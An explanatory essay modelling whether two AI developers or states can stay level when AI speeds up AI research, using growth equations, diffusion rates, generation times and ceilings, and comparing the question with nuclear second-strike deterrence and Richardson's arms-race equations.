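# Whether two rivals can stay level in AI when AI speeds up its own development

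## What a lead and parity mean

Developers competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) now use AI to do part of the work. If better AI speeds up AI research, the leading developer gets the bigger speed-up, and its lead may widen by itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists this among several dangers, arguing that AI that improves AI would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Whether two rivals that start level can stay level is a separate question, which first requires some definitions.

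A developer's or state's capability is what its best AI systems can do. Nobody can measure it directly, so every benchmark score or index is a proxy. Two rivals are at parity when their capabilities are equal or nearly equal.

Research automation is the use of AI for work that human AI researchers would otherwise do. In Ord's early examples, AI has found better algorithms for training neural networks, written code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. If automation goes far enough, it may set off an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI progress accelerates sharply because AI systems do the research.

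A developer's position depends largely on three assets. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train, test and run AI systems. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building or training AI systems. Weights and secrets are easier to take than data centres, because weights fit in a file and an employee can remember a secret. According to an archived blog post, *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, if the leading projects keep their algorithmic progress secret, the foremost could at some point have a substantial advantage over its nearest rival.

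### From Good to the rivalry between states

The mathematician I. J. Good described the feedback in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. In the passage on the intelligence explosion, he compared machines with people and did not consider what happens between two builders a few months apart.

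In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at length on the blog Overcoming Bias about how suddenly AI might take off. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, published the exchange in 2013 as an e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson reasoned from the economics of growth and compared AI to farming and industry. Yudkowsky replied in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that putting self-improving AI in the same category as farming nearly settles the argument.

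Yudkowsky made his case about races in another essay of the exchange, *Total Nano Domination*. He noted that computing never gave one country a lead that compounded until it took over the world, and he attributed this to supply chains, because a good idea in the laboratory still needed a new chip factory before it was worth anything. He then imagined states racing to run emulated human brains on computers, with the first only a day ahead of the rest. If the emulated researchers think ten thousand times faster than people, they do about a year of research in an hour, and they spend it on making themselves faster. He concluded that races become more unstable as a technology absorbs its own supply chain and its own research, even if all the racers start from roughly the same place. He meant the scenario as an illustration and said outright that he did not believe in it. He also allowed that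 the racers would stay together if they traded every improvement, or if most of the research that each one used came from outside.

Hanson answered in *Total Tech Wars* that people can frame any big technology as a war that one side must win, and that this framing can bring on the war. He said anyone who thinks AI is different should argue for it. He added that technological transitions make it less certain who will win, which hurts whoever is ahead. Yudkowsky replied that there are three kinds of technological landscape. On a smooth one, nobody comes to dominate even if everyone keeps secrets. On a steep one, advantages compound, so one participant pulls ahead unless they all share. On one with cliffs, a single discovery can let someone take over, however much they shared before. He thought nanotechnology's landscape was steep and AI's had cliffs. Neither man had a self-improving AI to measure,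 and the argument ended without agreement on how steep AI's landscape is.

By 2025 and 2026, the rivals discussed were usually the United States and China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how the idea of a race took hold in Washington. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. President Trump has since declared that whoever wins AI, wins. But Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not so far appear determined to race to superintelligence, so it may be less committed to the race than American speeches suggest.

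### Three measures of a lead

One can measure a lead as a level gap (the leader's capability minus the follower's), a ratio (the leader's capability divided by the follower's), or a time lag (the time since the leader had the follower's current capability). In the invented race below, the leader's capability starts at 10 in year 0, and its yearly growth rises from 20 per cent to 200 per cent. The follower takes the same path one year later.

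| Year | Leader | Follower | Level gap | Ratio | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 year |
| 2 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 1.5 | 1 year |
| 3 | 36 | 18 | 18 | 2.0 | 1 year |
| 4 | 108 | 36 | 72 | 3.0 | 1 year |

Measured only by the time lag, the follower keeps pace. But over the same four years the leader goes from one-fifth better than the follower to three times as good, and the level gap grows thirty-six-fold, because a year brings more progress at the end than at the start. Yudkowsky gives an extreme example in which one state gets an improvement fifty minutes before its rivals. At ten thousand times human speed, fifty minutes is about a year of research.

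A follower can even shorten its time lag while the level gap widens. Suppose it reaches 54 in year 4 instead of 36. If the leader grew smoothly through the year, it passed 54 between seven and eight months earlier, so the time lag has shrunk by about a third. But the level gap has tripled since year 3, from 18 to 54.

The time lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. Both are one year in the table because the follower repeats what the leader did. A follower short of compute would take longer to catch up, and one that could copy the leader's methods would take less time.

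Another weakness of level gaps and ratios is that they depend on the scale. Ord illustrates this with chess. Elo ratings, the usual scores for chess players, are logarithms of an underlying strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, and so exponentially in strength. If two programs both double in strength every year and one is a year behind, their gap in strength doubles annually while their gap in Elo stays at about 120 points. Neither description is more correct.

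The time lag stays the same under such changes of scale, because relabelling the levels does not change the date on which the leader passed them. This makes it the safest measure to report, but it is a poor guide to how much the lead matters. Judging that requires a scale tied to an effect of capability, such as the speed of research or economic output. A claim that a lead "widens" in level or ratio can be no better supported than its choice of scale.

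Even with a sensible scale, researchers do not agree on how to weight different abilities in a single ranking, as Ord points out. A developer may therefore lead in one field, trail in another and be level overall only under certain weights. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that governments are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power, so two rivals could be at parity without either believing it.

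### Stable, neutral and unstable parity

The fact that two rivals are level today is weak evidence that they will be level in two years, because parity can be a stable, neutral or unstable equilibrium, and all three look the same until something disturbs them. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is in a stable equilibrium, because it rolls back when nudged. On a level table the equilibrium is neutral, and the marble stays wherever the nudge leaves it. On top of an upturned bowl the equilibrium is unstable, and the slightest nudge makes the marble roll off and pick up speed.

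A lucky research result, or a data centre that opens a month early, might put one of two level rivals slightly ahead. Parity is stable if the resulting gap disappears, perhaps because the follower copies the result. It is neutral if the gap stays the same size, and unstable if the gap grows. Stronger feedback from capability to progress, represented by the exponent in the growth equation, tends to widen the gap, while diffusion, the follower's learning from the leader, tends to narrow it.

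Whether parity is stable can depend on how the lead is measured. In the invented race, a one-year head start stays at one year, so parity is neutral when the lead is measured as a time lag. It is unstable when the lead is measured as a ratio, because the same head start produces a growing ratio. Even neutral parity does not keep rivals equal for long, because small disturbances keep occurring and nothing reverses the earlier ones.

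A race can be stable without the rivals being level. A marble in a slightly tilted bowl still settles, but off-centre. Similarly, a follower can stay a fixed distance behind the leader, close enough to learn from it.

Even if parity is unstable, the gap need not grow forever. Ord expects any intelligence explosion to run into limits, which might come from hardware, algorithms or training data. If both rivals face the same limits, the leader would slow down as it approached them and the follower would catch up. The lead would therefore widen for a time and then close, and much would depend on what the leader did before it closed.

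### Acceleration, widening and power

Arguments about AI races often conflate three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that AI progress accelerates, that a lead widens, and that a wider lead gives the leader power over the rival.

Two rivals that share every improvement stay level however fast the field moves. They would stay level even through a full intelligence explosion if both had it at the same time. Evidence that AI speeds up AI research is therefore not enough to show whether a lead will grow.

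A lead can also widen without self-improving AI. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a modelling study from the American policy research organisation RAND, identifies two ways this can happen. The leader's systems can learn from data generated by deployment, and economic gains can pay for infrastructure that the follower cannot match. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a regime in which such asymmetries keep widening and progressively limit the follower's ability to contest the leader's position. In another regime in the same simulations, diffusion and the friction of building up capital reduce an early lead until the rivals converge.

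A lead in AI capability does not by itself give one side power over its rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Yudkowsky took that possibility seriously but warned against inferring it from a technical lead. In his example, a group gets self-replicating nanofactories a week before anyone else. It still has to design and debug the weapons or surveillance that would let it govern, and a week might not be nearly enough. In the comments under his *Singletons Rule OK* (2008), Yudkowsky told Hanson that he had been talking about large localized jumps in capability, and that Hanson had made the leap from there to total war.

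However, a lead can matter without widening. A constant time lag would be enough if some level of capability let the first side to reach it disable its rival before the rival reached it too. Analysts disagree about whether such a level exists. Some whom Rendall and colleagues cite worry that AI could find an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such efforts even by a superintelligence, and others hold that espionage would make any advantage short-lived. Belief in the third claim could do damage even if the claim is false because, according to Rendall and colleagues, fear of a first strike might make states quicker to attack in a crisis.

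### Companies, states and blocs

The two rivals could be companies, states, or blocs of allied states, and whether they can stay level may depend on which they are.

Companies in the same country can usually hire each other's staff and buy chips from the same suppliers, which helps a follower catch up. But a rich company can outspend a poor one until the poor one drops out, and a government can end the race by decree. Hanson quotes Carl Shulman, who took part in the 2008 debate, as thinking it very likely that an American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would nationalise a company with a decisive lead in emulated brains.

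A state's capability is that of its best developer. If the top American company stumbles and another American company takes its place, the ranking of companies changes but the American position barely moves. The lead between states should therefore change hands less often than the lead between companies, at least where one state has several strong developers. Borders also weaken diffusion by slowing the movement of chips and people, although spies can still carry information across them.

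States differ from companies most in power, because they have armies and, in some cases, nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky observed that existing missiles would still deter the owner of a crude new technology. A rival's lead that would ruin a company might leave a nuclear-armed state poorer but still hard to coerce.

When the rivals are blocs, much depends on how much their members share. Allies that pool compute and research have more to work with than any one of them would alone, but each has a reason to keep its best methods private. Yudkowsky raised this problem about an imagined race to emulate brains, in which a state that published its methods would have to trust that no partner was holding back a trick that let it run ten times faster.

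## When a small lead grows

Suppose that two rivals learn nothing from each other, and that each one's rate of progress depends only on the capability it already has. The usual equation for this is

Ȧ = k × A^p

where A is capability, Ȧ is the rate at which it rises, k is a constant that sets the pace, and p is the growth exponent. At p = 0 capability rises in a straight line. Between 0 and 1 it speeds up but grows more slowly than an exponential. At p = 1 growth is exponential, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. Above 1 the growth rate itself keeps rising, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

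### Two rivals on the same curve

If both rivals have the same k and p, the follower reaches every level a fixed time after the leader, because nothing in the equation depends on the date. This is true for every value of p. The online essay *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* compares the rivals to two identical cars accelerating one after the other up a motorway ramp, with the number of seconds between them staying the same.

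How the ratio changes depends on p. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the proportional growth rate, k × A^(p−1). When p is 1, this rate is k for both rivals, so the ratio stays fixed. When p is above 1, the more capable rival has the higher percentage growth rate, and the ratio grows. When p is below 1, it has the lower rate, and the ratio shrinks towards 1. The level gap widens for any p above 0, so when p is between 0 and 1, the gap widens even though the ratio shrinks.

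The table works through an invented case with p = 2 and k = 0.1, where the leader starts 10 per cent ahead.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Level gap | Ratio | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 2.44 | 2.00 | 0.44 | 1.22 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 9.17 | 5.00 | 4.17 | 1.83 | 0.91 |
| 9 | 110 | 10 | 100 | 11 | 0.91 |

The leader's curve reaches infinity at time 9.09 and the follower's at time 10. Few people expect anything real to do this. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) reports that the researchers behind one such model treat infinite progress as the point where the model breaks down. Most of the widening in the table happens just before that point. The ratio rises from 1.1 to 1.83 over the first eight units of time and then to 11 in the ninth, so the most alarming figure comes from the least trustworthy part of the curve.

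*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, applies the same p = 2 curve to national output. When two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, an eightfold difference in output stays eightfold, but on the p = 2 curve the larger economy's share keeps rising until, in principle, it produces almost everything. Forethought calls the piece speculative and finds the objection that laggards can copy the leader fairly convincing.

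Real rivals also differ in k, because one may have more compute or better researchers. Biologists have studied this case with the same equation, applied to molecules that copy themselves. Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, solve it for types of molecule that each have their own k. Below p = 1 every type persists, and their shares settle at fixed values. At p = 1/2, for example, a type whose k is 10 per cent higher than another's ends up 21 per cent more numerous. At p = 1 the type with the highest k crowds out the others, whatever the starting numbers. Above 1, in what biologists call "survival of the common", the outcome depends on the starting numbers as well as on k.

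If p is above 1 for two AI developers, the one with the higher percentage growth rate now will therefore eventually win. A head start raises that rate, but so does a higher k. To overtake a leader 10 per cent ahead, a follower needs a k just over 10 per cent higher at p = 2, but only about 2 per cent higher at p = 1.2. When p is only slightly above 1, a small head start gives little protection against a rival with slightly more resources.

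### How much diffusion parity needs

Now let the follower learn from the leader. If B is the follower's capability, its progress becomes

Ḃ = k × B^p + δ × (A − B)

where δ is the diffusion rate, the share of the remaining level gap that the follower closes per unit of time by learning. The condition for a lead to grow follows in three steps, provided the lead is small.

1. Let g be the leader's percentage growth rate, k × A^(p−1). One per cent more capability raises this rate by about (p − 1) per cent of itself.
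2. A leader that is 1 per cent ahead therefore outgrows the follower's own research by (p − 1) × g per cent of capability per unit of time. A leader 2 per cent ahead outgrows it by twice as much, so the percentage lead compounds at the rate (p − 1) × g.
3. Diffusion shrinks the percentage lead at the rate δ.

A small lead, measured as a ratio, therefore grows if (p − 1) × g is larger than δ and dies out if it is smaller. RAND's model of two economies also includes deployment and reinvestment, and has its own stability conditions.

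If p is 1.2 and capability grows at a continuous rate (g) of 1.4 a year, roughly a fourfold rise every year, then (p − 1) × g is 0.28 a year. For the rivals to stay level, diffusion must be fast enough to halve the gap on its own within about 2.5 years. If the growth rate quadruples to 5.6 a year, that time falls to about 7 months. These inputs are assumptions, and the calculation is not from a published study. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of the exponent p.

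| Growth exponent p | Halving time needed at growth of 1.4 a year | Halving time needed at growth of 5.6 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 9.9 years | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 2.5 years | 7 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 3 months |

The answer is very sensitive to p. The required speed of diffusion differs fourfold between p = 1.05 and p = 1.2, and nobody can measure AI progress well enough to tell those two values apart with confidence.

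Parity can also fail later even if the follower keeps copying equally well. With p = 1.2, the growth rate in the example quadruples by itself in about 2.7 years, after capability has risen roughly a thousandfold. If diffusion halves the gap every 2.5 years throughout, a 5 per cent lead grows to a little over 9 per cent in that time. The parity is unstable, but a rival could tolerate the instability for some years.

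Near parity, the time lag shrinks at the rate δ whatever the value of p, unlike the ratio between the rivals' levels. The lag is roughly the level gap divided by the leader's speed, and the feedback in research enlarges both in the same proportion, so only diffusion changes the lag. A follower that was nine months behind and is now six months behind may still be losing ground in ratio, so a falling lag is weak evidence that parity is stable.

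δ depends on publication, imitation, distillation and the leader's efforts to stop them. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a follower's equation of this form with a δ of 10.6 per cent a month, which halves a gap in about six and a half months. That rate would hold parity in every cell of the table except the last. However, Gan fitted the figure to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measuring it. In that scenario, the follower is six months behind and would need about twelve months to catch a leader that stopped.

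That catch-up time is twice the lag because diffusion weakens as the gap closes. The follower has less left to copy and must rely more on its own research. In a simplified version with constant research speeds, Gan works backwards from the lag and the catch-up time and finds that diffusion must supply about 80 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. With the same catch-up time, the share would be 94 per cent for a four-month lag and 58 per cent for an eight-month lag.

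Gan's rivals are also unequal. At the same capability and date, the follower's own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's pace. Such a follower cannot catch up while the leader continues at full speed, but diffusion can stop it from falling further behind. If the leader advances at a steady speed, the gap in capability level settles at the difference between the two research speeds divided by the diffusion rate δ. Suppose the leader adds 10 points a year, the follower's own research adds 4, and δ is 0.5 a year. The gap settles at 12 points, because copying then adds the 6 points a year that the follower needs to match the leader's pace. Halving δ through better secrecy would double the gap to 24 points.

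### Where the growth exponent comes from

Growth economics offers a way to derive p from the properties of research. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of ideas, which with slightly changed symbols reads

Ȧ = θ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and θ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers tend to duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. The exponent β is above 0 because ideas tend to get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

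When a fixed number of people do the research, the equation has the form Ȧ = k × A^p, where p = 1 − β, which is below 1. If two developers had equal staffs, the ratio of their levels of A would therefore move toward 1 even if neither learned anything from the other, because the leader would be working on harder problems.

AI researchers change the exponent because better software makes more of them. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version of the loop: better algorithms let a developer run more AI researchers on the same stock of compute, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Let A now measure how efficiently the software uses compute, and let C be the compute devoted to research. The amount of AI labour is then L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

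Ȧ = θ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, p = 1 + λ − β. This is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, which means the returns to research, λ/β, exceed 1. The same two developers could therefore go from converging to diverging as AI takes over their research, even if their relative position does not change at that point.

Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which determines whether p is above 1 but not by how much. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, the ratio is 1.67 and p is 1.2. If λ is 1 and β is 0.6, the ratio is the same but p is 1.4. At a given growth rate, parity then requires diffusion twice as fast. Since λ is at most 1 and β is above 0, p stays below 2 in this model, so the race in the first table is slightly more explosive than the model allows.

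Compute enters through k, which equals θ × C^λ. With λ at 0.5 and p at 1.2, about 4 per cent more compute offsets a rival's 10 per cent lead in software. This assumes each side's compute stays fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and adds a second loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In that paper's model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together overcome the diminishing returns to ideas.

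Ord points out that this derivation describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. Doubling A gives a developer twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because developers can also work on making the researchers smarter. A ratio of 2 between rivals in the model is like one having twice the other's staff. The model may understate a developer's lead if its system can solve problems that its rival's system cannot.

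### Faster than exponential, but short of a singularity

In models that raise capability to a power, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. In a paper of August 2026, Ord shows that this result comes from the choice of equation. If progress instead follows Ȧ = A × log(A), capability grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is faster than any ordinary exponential, but stays finite at every date. He thinks this equation is plausible if, for example, each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the total number of them grows.

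A small lead grows in ratio when the leader's growth rate, g, is rising faster in percentage terms than δ, the rate of diffusion. On Ord's A × log(A) curve, g rises by a constant percentage per unit of time, so a fixed rate of diffusion can hold two rivals level indefinitely, however fast they are both going. On a power curve with p above 1, the percentage rise is (p − 1) × g, which keeps growing as g does, so any fixed rate of diffusion eventually becomes too slow.

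Ord gives another example, in which a measure of intelligence grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the pattern continued, capability would stay finite at every date, so there would be no singularity, although the early figures might suggest one. The growth rate doubles between the first month and the second, but by the tenth month it is rising by only about 10 per cent of its own value each month. With Gan's δ of 10.6 per cent a month, a small lead between two rivals would widen for about nine months and then start to close, while both were still accelerating.

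Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period cannot show whether a process will reach a singularity, since that depends on the whole future curve. It is easier to tell whether a small lead is widening now, because this depends only on how the growth rate is changing and how fast the follower learns.

### The time needed to go round the loop

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but in practice a developer has to design, train and test a system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and he argues that it limits an intelligence explosion more than the size of each improvement does. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can be completed before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so no singularity is possible, however large the improvements. For a singularity to occur, generation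 times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period, and the gains must also add up without limit.

He illustrates the shrinking case with a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI researchers double the speed of computers, which doubles their own speed and halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, and computer speed becomes infinite after four years.

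Suppose two rivals follow this model, one a year behind the other, and no doubling can take less than three months. The leader is twice as fast as the follower at year 3 and eight times as fast at year 4. From year 5 it stays sixteen times as fast, because four doublings fit into the one-year lag. Without the three-month minimum, the leader would reach infinite speed at year 4, when the follower had completed only two doublings.

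Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum generation time, the time one round of AI self-improvement takes. Some loops, such as rewriting the software around a model, take seconds, but they improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research and probably run out of gains quickly. Designing better training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades. He expects an explosion to begin with exponential growth at human speed and accelerate as the generation time falls. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth would be exponential again, at a much faster rate, and would finally level off. If two isolated rivals stayed a constant time apart, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's would hold steady, climb, hold steady at a higher value, and then fall.

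A short lag matters more when generations are shorter. If each generation takes six months and the follower is one month behind, the leader has the better system for one month in six, and the two are level for the other five. If each generation takes one month, the same one-month lag keeps the leader a generation ahead all the time.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates how a small difference in capability grows when each improvement takes a fixed time to feed back into research. He uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. It is how strongly an improvement in capability raises research productivity, divided by how fast further progress gets harder. In Jones's model, with capability on a logarithmic scale, this number is λ/β. If it is above 1, small differences grow, but they multiply by at most that number in each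 development cycle, however much compute the developer has. With λ/β at 1.67 and a six-month cycle, a small lead can grow at most 2.8-fold in a year.

That limit would rarely matter at today's speeds. In the earlier example with growth of 1.4 a year, a small lead without diffusion grows only about 1.3-fold a year. The limit starts to matter when growth is about four times faster. The delay affects how quickly a lead grows but not whether it grows, so the parity condition stays the same.

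Burtsev then lets improvements pass between developers and finds that the group as a whole can become self-amplifying even if no single developer would be. This makes an intelligence explosion more likely, but it can make a lead less likely to grow. Suppose that two equal rivals each have a reproduction number of 0.8 from their own improvements and a further 0.4 from the other's. When both improve together, the effects add up to 1.2, and they accelerate. When one gets slightly ahead, its advantage returns 0.8 through its own loop but also gives its rival 0.4. The difference reproduces at only 0.4 and dies out. (The numbers are invented.)

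### When both rivals reach a ceiling

If both rivals face the same ceiling, the gap between them eventually closes, but it may grow very wide first. Suppose the race in the first table has a ceiling at 100, and progress slows in proportion to the room left below it. The leader, which starts 10 per cent ahead, is nearly six times as capable as the follower at about time 9.6. By time 10 the ratio has fallen to 3.6, and by time 11 the two are within 1 per cent of each other. The leader is more than twice as capable for less than two units of time. The follower reaches the ceiling one time lag (0.92 units) after the leader, so the period of large superiority cannot last much longer than the lag.

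Whether a ceiling is visible depends on the measure. Ord compares the percentage of tasks that a system gets right with the average time it runs before making a mistake. As reliability approaches 100 per cent, the time between mistakes grows without limit. If the leader gets 99.9 per cent right and the follower 99 per cent, the leader runs about ten times as long between mistakes, but its success rate is less than one percentage point higher. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a time horizon, which is the length of task that a system can complete. Ord notes that this measure is somewhat like the time between mistakes. A widening ratio between two systems' time horizons may therefore partly reflect both systems approaching the same ceiling on the tasks tested.

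The rivals' ceilings may also differ. A developer that cannot get the best chips or data may level off lower than its rival, so the ratio between them settles at the ratio of their ceilings instead of returning to 1. Burtsev points out that a major scientific advance can raise a ceiling. If the leader uses its temporary lead to make such an advance and keeps it secret, it can start to pull away again before the follower catches up.

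## Why unequal nuclear arsenals can balance

Nuclear-armed states can deter each other with very unequal arsenals. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that Russia had perhaps 4,400 usable warheads in January 2026 and China about 620. China is expanding its arsenal, but Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* reports that even 1,000 Chinese warheads would be only about a quarter of the present Russian or American stockpile. Yet Russia's sevenfold lead does not make it safe to attack China, because a small fraction of China's arsenal could destroy Russian cities.

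### What survives the first strike

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a surprise attack and still hit back. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made this the test of deterrence in a paper for RAND, which the journal *Foreign Affairs* carried in 1959. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, complained that American policy confused deterring the Soviet Union with matching its ability to strike first. What matters for deterrence is the number of warheads that would land in retaliation:

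warheads that land = warheads owned × share that survives × share that gets through

Suppose one state has 4,000 warheads and its rival has 400, and that the state with more warheads would not accept ten landing on its cities.

| Situation | Larger arsenal | Smaller arsenal | Ratio | Share that survives | Share that gets through | Warheads that land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4,000 | 400 | 10 | 10% | 50% | 20 |
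| Larger state doubles its arsenal | 8,000 | 400 | 20 | 10% | 50% | 20 |
| Larger state finds most of the launchers | 4,000 | 400 | 10 | 2% | 50% | 4 |
| Larger state builds missile defences | 4,000 | 400 | 10 | 10% | 10% | 4 |

Doubling the larger arsenal doubles the ratio, but the smaller state can still retaliate with 20 warheads. In the last two rows, the ratio stays at 10 but the deterrent fails. The smaller state can also misjudge its rival's numbers by a factor of two and be no less safe. That tolerance is useful now that New START, the treaty under which Russia and the United States declared their deployments, has expired.

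The second row assumes that extra attacking warheads do not lower the share of the defender's warheads that survives. That is reasonable for submarines at sea, which the attacker cannot find, but wrong for weapons in known places. Suppose the defender's 400 warheads sit in separate silos and each attacking warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its silo. On average, one attacking warhead per silo leaves 80 of the 400, two leave 16 and three leave about 3. If half of the survivors get through, an attack with 800 accurate warheads leaves the defender able to land only about 8, which is too few to deter the attack.

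Wohlstetter used this kind of arithmetic to rebut the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter put each bomber's chance of surviving at about one in a million, even in an excellent shelter. Rovere's figures allow a thousand missiles per bomber, so each missile would need only a 1.4 per cent chance of destroying its target to produce those odds.

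A country may deter an attack better by protecting its weapons than by building more. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a commentary on Wohlstetter's argument, argued against "minimum deterrence", the theory that a Soviet lead in arms was harmless as long as America could still destroy Soviet cities. It accepted his point that deterrence depends on what would be left after an attack, and concluded that American strength had to be overwhelming. But Wohlstetter's cost figures count against relying on a larger arsenal alone. One missile costing perhaps $16 million could destroy an unprotected bomber squadron costing half a billion dollars over five years. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one, so the defender did better to spend its money on hiding or sheltering the bombers it had.

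### Richardson's arms race

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, described how rivals react to each other's arms with a pair of equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews what became of them. With some letters changed to avoid a clash with the growth equation, they are

ẋ = m × y − a × x + u

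ẏ = n × x − b × y + v

x and y are the two states' levels of arms, and ẋ and ẏ are the rates at which those levels change. The coefficients m and n measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms. Before the First World War, for example, Britain aimed for a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. The coefficients a and b measure what Richardson called fatigue, which is how much the burden of a state's existing arms slows further arming. The constants u and v are grievances, which make a state arm even if its rival has no weapons.

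An equilibrium is a pair of arms levels at which both rates are zero. To see whether it is stable, follow one disturbance around the loop:

1. The first state adds one unit of arms. The second builds until its extra fatigue cancels its extra fear, which happens when it has added n/b units.
2. The first state reacts to those n/b units in the same way and adds m/a units for each of them, or mn/(ab) in all.
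3. If mn/(ab) is below 1, each round is smaller than the one before and the disturbance dies out. If it is above 1, each round is larger.

The equilibrium is therefore stable when ab > mn. The standard derivation gives the same condition. A disturbance that changes as e^(st) must satisfy s² + (a + b)s + (ab − mn) = 0. The two roots are real, with sum −(a + b) and product ab − mn, so both are negative if ab > mn and one is positive if ab < mn. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) interpret the condition as economic self-restraint outweighing mutual fear.

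The stable levels can be very unequal. If a and b are both 0.5 a year, m is 0.8, n is 0.1, u is 34 and v is 0, the first state settles at 100 units of arms and the second at 20. If the first adds 10 units, the second responds by adding 2, the first then adds 3.2 and the second 0.64, and both gradually return to their original levels.

Even when ab > mn, the equilibrium can become unstable if the states react too slowly. Faria and Martynyuk show this in a version of the model where both states respond to past arms levels after a delay. By their formula, the equilibrium in the example above stays stable if the delay is less than about two years. They also found that an earlier analysis had put the maximum delay three times too high.

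An unstable arms race is not the same as unstable parity, however. Suppose the two states have identical coefficients and grievances. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

rate of change of (x − y) = −(a + m) × (x − y)

The gap always shrinks, and it shrinks faster the more strongly the states react to each other. If m is larger than a, both arsenals grow without limit even as they become more equal. Richardson worried about the total level of arms because he thought a runaway race could end in war. Smith adds that such a race could in principle end in bankruptcy instead.

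Second-strike deterrence is a reason to expect m and n to be small. A state that is sure it can land enough warheads in retaliation has little need to build more when its rival adds another thousand. In *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, Brito and Intriligator (1974) based an arms-race model on a model of nuclear war and found that a stable level of armaments exists.

Richardson's equations fit real military spending poorly. Smith reports that most surveys found only limited evidence that rivals respond to each other's spending in the stable way the equations describe. India and Pakistan fit better from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. That would make sense if nuclear weapons weakened the urge to match the other side's spending, though one pair of countries cannot establish that they do. Steady growth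 in two states' arsenals is also weak evidence that they are reacting to each other, since each may be arming for domestic reasons or against a third country.

### Warheads do not build warheads

In Richardson's equations a state's own arms carry a minus sign, so the more it has, the slower it adds to them, but in the growth equation for AI, capability carries a plus sign. If +c × x replaces −a × x in the first equation, and +c × y replaces the matching term in the second, the gap between two otherwise identical states changes at the rate (c − m) × (x − y). The gap therefore widens whenever c, the effect of a state's stock on its own growth, exceeds m, the strength of its reaction to its rival. The gap can widen without the ratio rising, because a rising ratio still requires a growth exponent above 1.

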